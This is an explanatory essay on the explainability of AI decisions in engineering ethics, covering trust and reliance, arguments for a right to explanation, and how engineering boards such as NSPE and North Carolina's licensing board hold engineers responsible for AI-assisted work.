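# Explainability of AI Decisions in Engineering Ethics and Its Relation to Trust

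## What it means to explain an AI decision, and to trust one

Explainability is the capacity of an AI system, or of the people responsible for it, to give a particular person information that helps them understand a decision. It matters to engineering ethics because engineers have long had to answer for what they build, and more and more of what they build contains software whose behaviour comes from data instead of written rules. An engineer can usually defend the size of a beam by showing the calculation, but may have nothing comparable to show for a system that picks which bridge to inspect next.

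MYCIN, an early AI research program from the 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, used hand-written rules, and its users could ask which rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Most current AI systems come from machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs match recorded examples. The function contains no list of rules to consult, so researchers in explainable AI develop other ways to explain its outputs.

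### Two invented examples

Suppose a water utility uses a machine-learning model to rank its pipes for replacement. The model uses each pipe's age, material, diameter, length, soil, water pressure and past breaks to estimate the probability that it will break. Engineers replace pipes from the top of the list until the year's budget runs out. A resident whose street has flooded twice may want to know why the main outside is four hundredth on the list, and the engineer who signs the replacement plan would probably want to know too.

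In *Predictive Rehabilitation of Clean Water Customer Connections Leveraging Machine Learning Algorithms*, Latifi, Sharafodin and Gheibi (2026) trained several models of this kind on records from a Tehran network with about 205,000 customers and more than 88,000 recorded failures.

The other invented example is a delivery robot, a wheeled box that carries groceries along the pavement and sometimes stops or swerves for no reason that people nearby can see. Robots like it now operate in more than 80 cities, according to Living Streets' *Delivery Robots*. In Connecticut Public's *Sidewalk delivery robots are colonizing city sidewalks and raising concerns* (2026), the journalist Ainsley Harris described one model that weighs 220 pounds empty, and a man in Chicago who needed stitches near his eye after stumbling into a robot's flag. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed cleaning robots at a large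 European airport, and their *Walking with Robots* discusses how a sudden halt can leave people unsure whether to go ahead or wait for the machine to pass.

The two examples differ in who needs the explanation. The pipe model's users are professionals with time to study its output. Most people who meet the robot are bystanders who didn't choose to deal with it and have a second or two to work out what it will do. Certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers may want explanations of either system. "Recipient" is the general word for the person an explanation is for.

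### How a model can be accurate when nobody can state its rule

Conventional engineering calculations start from an explicit formula. For instance, water pressure puts a stress of *pD*/2*t* on the wall of a thin pipe, where *p* is the pressure, *D* the diameter and *t* the wall thickness. Each symbol stands for something an engineer can measure, the formula follows from a balance of forces, and a reviewer who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. Physical models of ageing pipes extend this approach to the loads that soil and traffic impose. *Integrating machine learning and multi-criteria decision analysis for health risk management* (Sangroula, Viñas and colleagues, 2026), a study of a water network in southern Sweden, notes that these models need extensive and costly inspection data. Records of past breaks cost much less than such data.

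In machine learning, developers choose a broad family of functions, a measure of error and a set of past cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm searches the family for a function with low error on those cases. Developers then test the function on cases they held back and, if it predicts those well, usually put it to use (Stein and Raidl, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, 2026). Nothing in the procedure favours a function that a person can read. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention early on to the change of aim from traditional statistics, which seeks a simple picture of how inputs relate to an outcome, to algorithmic modelling, which seeks only a function that predicts well (*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, 2026).

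The Swedish study makes the difference easy to see, because Sangroula's team trained both sorts of model on the same pipes. Their logistic regression multiplies each input *x* by a fixed weight *w*, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*x*ₘ))

An engineer can read the weights and see whether each input raises or lowers the answer. The random forest averages the answers of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the pipe. The team searched over forests of 30 to 300 trees, each at most six questions deep. A tree of that depth can have 64 endings, so the largest forest could have had more than 19,000. Anyone with the file could print them all, but reducing them to a short rule would lose part of what the forest does.

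The forest still predicted somewhat better. Given one pipe that had broken and one that had not, it scored the broken pipe higher about 90 per cent of the time, against 86 per cent for the logistic regression. The test section contained only 35 pipes with a recorded break, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Sangroula and colleagues could calculate both figures without knowing the forest's rule, because measuring accuracy only requires comparing a model's outputs with what happened.

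Neural networks, the usual choice for interpreting a robot's camera images, are even harder to explain. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps governed by adjustable numbers called weights, and a large one may have billions of them. The training procedure is well understood, and students in a first course often program it themselves, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). But the trained network has too many relevant factors for anyone to survey. Stein and Raidl argue that the course of training is also opaque, even to designers with full access to it, partly because small differences in the starting weights or the data can lead to quite different networks. Publishing the code would therefore end the secrecy without reducing this kind of opacity.

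The difference from conventional practice is still one of degree. Engineers routinely use coefficients fitted to experiments decades ago and structural software whose intermediate steps no one reads. But they know the equations the software solves, and a rough hand calculation will usually show whether its answer is plausible. They have no such calculation for the four-hundredth pipe on the utility's list unless they go back to a physical model and pay for the inspections.

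### Kinds of explanation

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or to the process behind it. The definition is deliberately broad.

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output, so its own rule can serve as the explanation. The logistic formula above is an example, at least when it has few inputs. For an opaque model, engineers usually turn to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has made its decision. One common type is feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for an output, though there are several ways to calculate the shares. For the invented utility, it might assign most of a pipe's high score to age and a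 little to clay soil. Another type, the counterfactual explanation, states what change in the inputs would have led to a different decision. For example, if the utility had laid this pipe in 1990 instead of 1955, the pipe would not be on this year's list.

Some systems also give stated reasons, in words or on a display. The field study *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* (2025) tested a street robot with a peephole through which passers-by could read what the robot was uncertain about, such as the path ahead. People stepped in to help 29 times, and in 27 of those cases they had read the message. A log is a time-stamped record of what the system did, without reasons. For the invented delivery robot, it would hold sensor readings, speeds and braking commands. An investigator could learn from it that the robot braked just after its software registered an obstacle, but not why the software mistook a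 shadow for one.

Any of these explanations, except a model's own rule, can be clear but wrong. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and separate it from decision accuracy, which is whether the decision was correct. The pipe model might rightly flag a failing main because of its age, while the explanation gives soil as the reason. The utility would replace the right pipe but believe something false about its network, which could cost it money when it next chose where to lay mains. Faithfulness also conflicts with simplicity, since an explanation short enough for a resident will leave out detail that the model's developer needs.

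Explaining one decision is also different from explaining how a system works in general. Sangroula and colleagues give the general kind of explanation for their forest. They shuffled the values of one input at a time among the pipes and measured how much worse the predictions became. Age mattered most, followed by material and length. This is useful to a planner, but it does not explain a particular main's rank to a resident, since a fairly new pipe might owe its rank to an input that matters little across the network.

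An explanation can account for one event without showing how a system generally makes decisions. In 2026, a cluster of delivery robots blocked a pavement in Chicago. Their operator, Coco, explained afterwards that a deployment error had made several robots reroute at the same moment as they left their station (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). This explains why the pavement was blocked that morning but gives almost no idea of how the robots choose their routes. The explanation also came from the company, not the robots, so the definition of explainability has to include the people responsible for a system.

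Transparency is broader than explainability. It means making honest and relevant information about a system available, including logs, design documents and test results. For example, a utility that uses AI to rank pipes by their likelihood of failure could publish each year how many of its top-ranked pipes turned out to be failing. This would make the system more transparent without explaining why any particular pipe was ranked where it was.

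### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at risk. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See), a widely used review of the psychology, treats trust as an attitude and distinguishes it from reliance, which is behaviour, such as following a system's advice or overriding it. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller and have no time to switch it on. Someone else may have to use a system they distrust, like a utility engineer whose manager insists on the model's ranking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives the possibility of having to use a distrusted system as one reason to measure reliance separately from trust.

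Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system and its makers that justify depending on it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in what the system can do would, at least in theory, change the trust. If the pipe model got much worse and its users went on trusting it as before because they liked its maps, their trust was unwarranted even in the years when the model did well.

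Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in machines at all. Annette Baier held that trusting someone means relying on their goodwill, not just on their dependable habits. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies this to AI systems, which have no goodwill, and concludes that they are unsuitable for the kind of trust people place in each other. The objection has force when trust means relying on goodwill, but engineers and psychologists mostly use the word to mean willingness to depend on something. Baier's sense also applies to a system's makers, who can have goodwill or lack it.

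Reliance can go wrong in two ways, as the utility example shows.

| | The engineers rely on the model | The engineers do not rely on the model |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is reliable** | Justified reliance: they dig where it ranks pipes highest and find failing mains | Undertrust: they set a good ranking aside, and mains burst that they could have replaced |
| **The model is unreliable** | Overtrust: they replace sound pipes while failing ones stay in the ground | Justified caution: they fall back on inspection and their own judgement |

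Both errors have happened with older kinds of automation. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course until it ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

The table treats a system as either reliable or not, but most systems are right in some cases and wrong in others. In the Swedish test, the forest flagged 39 pipes as likely to break. Of these, 21 had a recorded break and 18 did not, and the forest missed another 14 that did. An engineer who accepted every flag would rely too much on the forest in some cases, and one who ignored every flag would rely too little on it in others. Researchers therefore often define appropriate reliance case by case, as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. This is hard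 to measure, because a person who agreed with the system from the start may have judged its advice well or not judged it at all. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequence of steps in which people typically made their own decision, then saw the system's advice and could change their minds.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how well the system performs, and it can differ from one part of the system's work to another. The utility's engineers might reasonably trust the model on cast-iron mains, for which they have seventy years of records, and doubt it on a plastic they began laying recently. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) argues that designers should try to prevent both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust. By that standard, an explanation does harm if it makes everyone trust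 a poor model more.

### Accountability and bias

Accountability is the obligation of a person or organisation to answer for a decision and bear its consequences. An explanation can help them answer for the decision, but it is not accountability, since a company can explain exactly why its robot injured someone and still refuse to pay compensation. The robot cannot be accountable in this sense because it cannot bear consequences.

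Bias here means systematic error or disadvantage that falls more heavily on some groups than on others. It can enter a model through its records without anyone intending it. The invented utility's model uses reported pipe breaks. If residents of one district report fewer leaks, perhaps because earlier complaints achieved nothing, their pipes will look healthier than they are and rank lower on the list. Leaving sensitive information out of the model does not necessarily help, because another input may act as a proxy, meaning that it carries information about what was left out. Even if the utility's engineers never supply household income, the age and material of the pipes in a street could still reveal a good deal about it.

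## The case that AI systems must be able to explain their decisions

Many researchers and policy bodies hold that AI systems should not make important decisions unless they can explain them. Some of their arguments concern what people need in order to sensibly trust a machine or to deal with institutions that have power over them. Others concern who is responsible when something goes wrong. These arguments support giving different explanations to different recipients, and not all of them require the explanation to come from the machine.

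### The argument from trust

In 2017 the computer scientist Michael Winikoff proposed three prerequisites for people to appropriately trust an autonomous system, meaning software that makes decisions and acts on them without waiting for human approval. One is recourse, a way for people to get compensation through the courts or insurance if the system harms them. Another is explanation, which means that a person can ask the system why it made a particular decision and get an answer they can follow. The last is verification and validation, the work engineers do before release to show that a system will behave as it should. Winikoff thinks that for autonomous systems this work has to include mathematical proof, because they can behave in too many ways for testing to cover.

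In outline, the argument for including explanation runs:

1. People should trust an autonomous system only if they have good reason to expect it to behave well, and some protection for when it doesn't.
2. Verification gives them a reason in advance, but no system is perfect, and even a correct decision can look wrong to the person it affects.
3. Recourse gives them protection, but someone who seeks compensation needs evidence of what caused the harm.
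4. An explanation helps people recognise a decision that is surprising but correct, and supplies part of the evidence when a decision does harm.
5. Therefore appropriate trust requires explanation as well as verification and recourse.

Much of the case for explanation concerns decisions that surprise people. *How to make robots that we can trust*, a popular article by Winikoff in The Conversation, gives the example of software that assigns tasks to rescuers after a disaster. An assignment may seem odd to one rescuer but be right for the whole operation. Without a reason, the rescuer can only obey blindly or ignore what may be a good instruction. Winikoff also cites a 1981 study of doctors' attitudes to diagnostic programs by Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, the main developer of MYCIN. The doctors rated the ability to explain advice as a program's most important attribute and did not insist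 on perfect accuracy.

That study shows what doctors said they wanted, but it does not show that explanations would lead them to rely on the right advice. Winikoff called the prerequisites "educated guesses" because nobody had yet run the experiments. People also trust some machines, such as lifts, without any explanation. A defender of the argument could answer that lifts rarely do anything surprising. But then the need for explanation depends on how predictable a system is, and a sufficiently predictable robot might not need to explain itself.

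The invented delivery robot is not that predictable. According to the argument, when it stops dead in front of someone, it should be able to answer "why did you do that?" Winikoff discusses a method that represents a system's behaviour as a tree of goals, with larger goals divided into smaller ones, and explains an action by naming the goal it served and the belief that triggered it. The robot might report that it stopped because it was trying to cross the road and had detected a car. The researcher Maaike Harbers tested several such rules on people, using a simulated firefighter with 26 goals, and found that no single rule gave the preferred explanation for every action. People preferred to hear the goal for some actions and what the firefighter was going to do next for others.

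A robot also has several parts, any of which can cause a mistake. Winikoff (2024), in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, points out that research on explainable AI concentrates on single components, such as one machine-learning algorithm, and argues that engineers need ways to explain whole systems. The robot's route planner could correctly report that it braked for an obstacle, but this would not help an engineer find out why the camera software had reported an obstacle on an empty pavement.

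The engineers who decide where to dig are the people whose trust in the pipe-ranking model matters most. They need explanations mainly for rankings that surprise them. If the model ranks a fairly new main third and the explanation cites acidic soil, they can check a soil map before paying to dig. Winikoff's original argument set aside systems that keep learning after release, so it would need some extension to cover a model that the utility retrains every year.

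### The argument from self-advocacy

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its schoolteachers, and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses this case to argue for a moral right to explanation, whether or not the law grants one. She bases the right on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution. This includes having some say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.

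The argument has this form:

1. Some institutions make decisions that seriously affect people who cannot realistically avoid them.
2. These institutions are fair and legitimate only if the people affected can engage in informed self-advocacy.
3. People cannot do that without knowing the relevant rules and the reasons for them.
4. Institutions can provide this information at a tolerable cost.
5. Therefore the people affected have a right to it.

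Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing is not an adequate substitute for an explanation, using the case of Kyle Behm. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs for which he was qualified and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red". Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal regulator. Most applicants do not have a father who is a lawyer, and given only the score, they would not know what the employer took it to measure or whether it was sensible to use in hiring.

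The cost premise looks harder to defend. A simple explanation may be too crude to help anyone, while a detailed one, fitted to each person, would be very expensive. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a high-level description of the rules and the main reasons for them, along with free access to experts who can help people use it. Caseworkers in welfare offices already do this. People who want to plan also need to know what generally leads to the outcome they want, such as which habits make a borrower likely to repay. None of this requires explaining how the software reached a particular output. The right also applies equally to a human bureaucracy that keeps its rules secret.

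A water utility usually has no local competitor, so the resident whose street flooded is in the position Vredenburgh describes. The resident should be able to learn that the utility ranks mains by how likely they are to break, that it relies on reported breaks, and why it thinks this is the best use of its budget. They might then realise that the neighbours never reported their leaks, or argue that the utility should give more weight to the damage a burst would do. They would also need someone at the utility to talk to. The planning part of the argument is weaker here, because a resident can't do much about the age of a water main.

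The right to an explanation applies less strongly to the delivery robot, because Vredenburgh limits it to high-stakes decisions. A pedestrian who waits three seconds for a robot to move has no claim to an explanation. If robots block a wheelchair user's route to work every morning, that person has a stronger claim, but needs to see the operator's rules about where its robots may go and have a way to get them changed.

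Several recent papers dispute that people have a right to an explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that the most plausible versions of this right are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people need. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Their argument has some merit for the pipe model, since an independent audit of the break records would probably protect more residents than sending each of them an explanation. But the auditor would start from those records, which omit some leaks that residents know about.

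Cordasco and Véliz made a different objection in 2026. An explanation is useful for self-advocacy only if it is true and other people can check it. They argue that in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria along the way, meeting both conditions makes the decisions less accurate. Self-advocacy therefore can't support a general right to what they call thick explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify one in particular cases. Hiring a researcher is plausibly open-ended in this way, but ranking pipes is less so because everyone agrees on what counts as a break. The objection also applies less to Vredenburgh's modest version, a right to know the general rules, than to a right to detailed reasons for every decision.

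Transparency may also matter regardless of what people do with explanations. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system can violate these duties. The duties cover both what decision-makers believe about people and how they act on those beliefs. On this view, the utility might wrong a resident by relying on a ranking without knowing whether the model had taken the relevant facts about the street into account, even if the resident never asked for an explanation.

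### The argument from accountability

The computer scientist Virginia Dignum organises responsible AI around accountability, responsibility and transparency. Dignum defines accountability as a system's capacity to explain and justify its decisions to users and others, which requires the explanation to come from the mechanisms that produced the decision. She places people's duty to answer for what the system does mostly under responsibility.

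In 2018, Luciano Floridi and colleagues, writing for the European group AI4People, combined intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works) under the name "explicability". They added it as a fifth principle for AI to four taken from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly). They argued that the other four depend on it. For example, people can't tell whether a system is doing good or harm unless they have some understanding of what it does.

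Put together, the two accounts give an argument like this:

1. When an AI system does harm, some person or organisation should answer for it.
2. To answer properly, they have to say why the system did what it did and whether that was justified.
3. If no one can trace the decision, no one can say this, and everyone involved can blame the machine.
4. Therefore engineers must build AI systems so that someone can trace and explain their decisions.

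After a delivery robot injures someone, accountability requires a record that lets an investigator work out which part failed and who had approved it. The explanation can be long and technical, and it can take weeks. If a water main that a model ranked as low priority bursts and floods a hospital, the utility's managers should be able to tell the regulator which version of the model they used, why it ranked the pipe low and who accepted the ranking. A company can pay for the damage without understanding the cause, but paying does not prevent the next failure. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that one purpose of accountability is to stop mistakes from recurring, which is harder when nobody knows why they happened.

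The principle spread quickly. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle. However, they counted explainability, interpretability, disclosure and communication as transparency, and the guidelines differed widely on what organisations should make transparent and why. The figure therefore shows broad agreement that people should get more information about AI systems, but not that all 73 sets of guidelines recommended that the systems explain their decisions.

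### Is this a double standard?

People are often bad at explaining their own decisions. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that people often decide on hunches and first impressions they are unaware of, and invent respectable reasons afterwards. A loan officer may turn down an applicant for looking scruffy and sincerely cite the applicant's finances. If society accepts such explanations from loan officers, it seems unfair to demand a full account of a machine's inner workings, especially if the demand prevents the use of systems that make better decisions.

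Zerilli and colleagues think an explanation of an automated decision should resemble the ones people give each other, which mention beliefs and goals and usually take a few sentences. They object to the further demand to see inside the system. People do seem to hold algorithms and humans to different standards. Young (2022) reports that the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think algorithms trouble us more because we wrongly believe we understand how other humans decide.

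Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the objection to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if it is, then the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Someone can accept the first premise and still doubt the second, because people have much more experience of how humans go wrong than of how machines do. Buijsman mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed the car down on the highway. Even a tired human driver does not make that mistake, so other drivers and road engineers are not prepared for it.

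Another reply, from Buijsman, is that even an imperfect human explanation gives other people something to judge. Suppose a planner says that a main can wait because it is only twenty years old. A colleague can object that plastic pipe from those years has been failing early, and the objection is sound whatever the planner's real motive was. The same could hold for a machine's stated reasons, but only if they have some connection with its decisions. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) warn in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* that an explanation invented without regard to the system's actual reasoning can be worse than none.

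A model also applies the same mistake to every pipe in the network, whereas one planner's bad hunch affects a few streets and other planners probably have different hunches. Vredenburgh describes an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments that assumed people earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Many claimants had seasonal or irregular work, so the system sent many mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could contest their notices without finding out exactly how the system had processed their case.

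This is a good reason to hold automated systems to a higher standard, but it supports explaining the general method more than explaining each decision. The trouble in the Australian case was that claimants didn't know the rule, which was simple enough for anyone to understand. Those who would rely on testing instead of explanation also point out that an error repeated thousands of times leaves a pattern that testers can find. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that two kinds of situation call for a double standard. The objection works well against a blanket demand to see inside every system, but it does little to weaken the demand for reasons that people can check.

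### Does the machine itself have to explain?

The self-advocacy argument does not require a machine to explain itself. Vredenburgh assigns the duty to explain to decision-makers and free experts, and allows that some of the experts could be AI systems when less is at stake. The accountability argument requires the machine to keep adequate records. On Dignum's version, the explanation must also follow from how the system actually decided, but an engineer or investigator can put it into words. Muralidharan and Savulescu go further, arguing that being able to justify a decision matters more than a transparent algorithm, both for people who want to challenge the decision and for people deciding whether to rely on it.

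Buijsman reaches a similar position by a different argument, holding that the final decision must be explainable but the AI that contributed to it need not be. Explaining the decision without explaining the AI is difficult when the AI's output is practically the decision, as when a doctor has to accept or reject a computer's diagnosis. It is much easier when the AI does an earlier part of the work. In one system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the AI suggests which tests would be most informative, and doctors then make the diagnosis from test results they understand. At one health insurer, the AI approves straightforward claims and employees judge the rest without its help, so a person can give the reasons for every rejection.

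The utility could try something similar by letting the model choose which mains to inspect and having engineers use the inspection results to decide which to replace. Residents whose pipes passed inspection would get an ordinary engineering explanation. But the insurer's system makes only favourable decisions by itself, while the utility's model would make an unfavourable one whenever it left a pipe off the inspection list. The residents served by those pipes would still need an explanation of the model's ranking, though an engineer could give it.

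The robot can't pass its decisions to a person in this way, because it has to brake before anyone could review them. Its operator can explain the decisions later to an investigator or a court, but a pedestrian in front of the robot needs to know now whether it is about to move, and only the robot is there to show them. This is the strongest case for a machine that explains itself, but the explanation has to be very short, perhaps only a light or a few words on a screen.

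## The case that the responsible engineer must be able to explain them

Long before machine learning, the engineering profession made a named person responsible for explaining each technical decision, and that person can lose their licence for approving work they do not understand. Regulators and professional bodies in North America and Europe now apply the same principle to AI. Engineers may use almost any tool, but they must understand and defend the work they produce with it. On this view, whether the engineer who signs a pipe replacement plan can explain it matters more than whether the model that ranked the pipes is explainable.

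One reason to put the duty on a person is that a machine cannot bear consequences. The American Society of Civil Engineers, ASCE (2024), gives this as a ground for its policy that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. An engineer who could lose a licence also has a reason to refuse to sign, and that refusal may prevent a failure that an explanation could only account for afterwards. It is less clear how strong this incentive is in practice. According to the Florida newsletter that carries Raybon (2025), *Regulation in the AI Era*, the state board processed 192 complaints about engineering practice in a year when it renewed more than 41,000 licences. It suspended two licences and revoked none.

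### Responsible charge and the seal

In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers, who put a personal seal on the documents they take responsibility for. According to *Signing and Sealing of Documents*, an opinion from the National Society of Professional Engineers, the seal means that the engineer prepared or directly supervised the work, believes it meets the usual standards, and considers it ready for a code official to review.

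The rule governing the engineer's seal is called responsible charge. The model law that state boards draw on defines it as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. NSPE adds that the engineer must take part from conception to completion, and that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them is not enough.

An engineer in North Carolina who can't explain the engineering decisions behind a design is not in responsible charge of it, even if the design is good. *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge* (Tripp, 2024), by the licensing board's lawyer, lists the requirements of the rule in force since May 2024. Licensees must have the authority to change or reject the work at any stage, know its scope and limitations, and accept full responsibility for it. They must also be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail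 to show that they know the work. If a dispute arises, they must prove all this from records, calculations and drawings.

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes advisory opinions on real and hypothetical cases, has changed its mind about how much of the work the engineer must do personally. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm sealed plans that he had no time to check in detail, because he trusted the people who drew them. The board called this unethical, and read "direction and control" so literally that he would have had to do every task himself. Many engineers protested that firms did not work like that. In *Use of CADD System*, a 1990 opinion on computer-aided design, the board decided that an engineer could seal work that others had prepared, with or without a computer, after checking it "in some detail", because a code of ethics should not set an impossible standard.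 The board also warned against adopting a computer's solution that the engineer "neither prepared nor fully understands".

NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, a later opinion, considers a case similar to that of the invented water utility. A public agency chose a repair method for each segment of its underground lines and hired a firm to draw the plans. It wanted the firm's engineer to seal the drawings but never gave the firm the data on the lines' condition. The board said that sealing them would be unethical. The engineer was qualified and had reviewed the drawings, but had made none of the decisions and had no means of checking them. An engineer who turns a model's top forty mains into a replacement plan without examining the break records is in much the same position. The board's remedy was for the agency's own engineers to seal the drawings, since they had made the decisions,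 but the utility cannot do the equivalent because a model cannot hold a licence.

### NSPE Case 24-2

The board considered current AI tools in NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, one of five new cases that the newsletter PE Matters (2025) announced in September 2025. Engineer A is an experienced environmental engineer who is technically strong but less confident as a writer. The mentor who used to check Engineer A's drafts has just retired. A client wants a report on a groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data from a site that Engineer A has observed for over a year. The client also wants plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A uses AI for both jobs without telling the client.

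For the report, Engineer A enters the client's information into an AI program and refines the draft with a few prompts. Engineer A then checks the key facts against journal articles, searches the web for copied phrasing, rewords some passages, and seals the draft. The client finds it satisfactory, though it reads as if two people had written it. For the plans, Engineer A uses a drafting tool that is new to the market and that they have never tried, gives the result a cursory review, and adjusts a few elements to suit the site. The client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations require.

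The board found that Engineer A had kept the report under their direction and control, because they knew the subject and had checked the text thoroughly, much as they would have checked an intern's draft. But it faulted them for uploading the client's private information without permission, which it considered equivalent to making it public, and for not citing the necessary technical sources. None of these findings depended on whether Engineer A could explain how the program had composed its sentences.

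The plans were a clearer failure. The board decided that using the drafting tool was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A had not kept responsible charge of its output before sealing it. Engineer A should have set the guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenged what the tool proposed, and accepted the result only after understanding it and confirming that it met professional standards. The board contrasted this with NSPE's *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998), in which a chemical engineer with no construction experience bought a design program and began offering to design facilities. That engineer was not competent in the field, whereas Engineer A was competent but had not applied that competence to the plans.

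The opinion is hard to reconcile with the definition of responsible charge it quotes. Under that definition, reviewing a finished document is not enough, yet the board accepted the report because Engineer A had reviewed it thoroughly. Perhaps the board treated the plans differently because Engineer A already knew the site and could check a factual text line by line, whereas plans contain many design decisions that somebody has to make, but it does not say so. A careful reader could also have found the errors in the plans without knowing anything about the tool, so the case gives little guidance on AI systems whose mistakes cannot be found by reading their output.

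The board concluded that Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it, although ethical principles favour openness when AI plays a substantial role. Its discussion went further, suggesting that AI had shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work. In practice, contracts may settle whether engineers must disclose AI use. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), an interview study for American engineering firms, reports that some infrastructure owners have begun to add terms on acceptable AI use and disclosure.

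### What regulators ask engineers to understand, justify and record

North Carolina has gone further than most. Its licensing board approved the *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* in July 2025. The guidelines repeat that licensees must be able to answer questions about their decisions, and add that a licensee who uses AI must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The four duties in the 2024 rule do not include reproduction. The guidelines also say that licensees should give AI tools only data they have verified, and keep records of the inputs, the processing methods, their assessments of the tool and their checks on the results.

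Other American boards ask for less. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) concludes that the existing rules are adequate and that engineers should review AI outputs to make sure they are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted principles. In 2025, NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, adopted an intermediate position that calls for independent checks before use and for verifiable results with clear documentation of methods, data sources and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent this position to its licensees with a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), which notes that the position is not Idaho law.

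Texts from Britain, Canada and Europe vary just as much. The Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of Ethical Principles for the engineering profession* (2026), published in February, covers all of British engineering. Its new fifth principle is on responsibility for the future of technology, which the Engineering Council (2026) links to fast-moving technologies such as AI. APEGA, Alberta's regulator, first published its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) as a short practice notice. PEGNL, the regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, approved its much longer *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) in May. *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*, by Cortis, Edman and colleagues, gives the advice of a working group that Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering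 bodies, set up in 2025.

| | What engineers must understand | How they must justify the work | What they must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering | Enough to tackle the project, especially in new areas, including assumptions and uncertainty | Work should be "justified" and "evidence-based"; engineers communicate what they don't know | Nothing specific |
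| APEGA | The risks and limitations of the tool and the validity of its results; otherwise they should not use it | Confirm that results are accurate and appropriate, as with a calculator or lookup table | Nothing specific to AI; the usual standard for authenticating work applies |
| PEGNL | The tool's limitations, and the principles and assumptions built into it | Test the tool on problems with known answers, look for conditions in which it fails, and verify outputs independently | The tool and version, the part it played, the checks made and the sources used |
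| Cortis and colleagues | The work itself, "sufficiently", and broadly how the tool operates | Argue from established engineering principles, evidence and standards | AI use that influences technical decisions, with links back to source data |

These texts also differ in how binding they are. The British statement describes its contents as principles, not rules, while engineers who ignore the Newfoundland guideline could face discipline and cannot use faulty software as a defence. The Newfoundland guideline also requires engineers to disclose AI use that materially influences their work, whereas NSPE's board declined to find such a duty. Cortis and colleagues match the checks to the risk. Tidying a report's wording needs only a basic review, while anything that affects safety or formal approval needs verification, traceable data and an independent reviewer.

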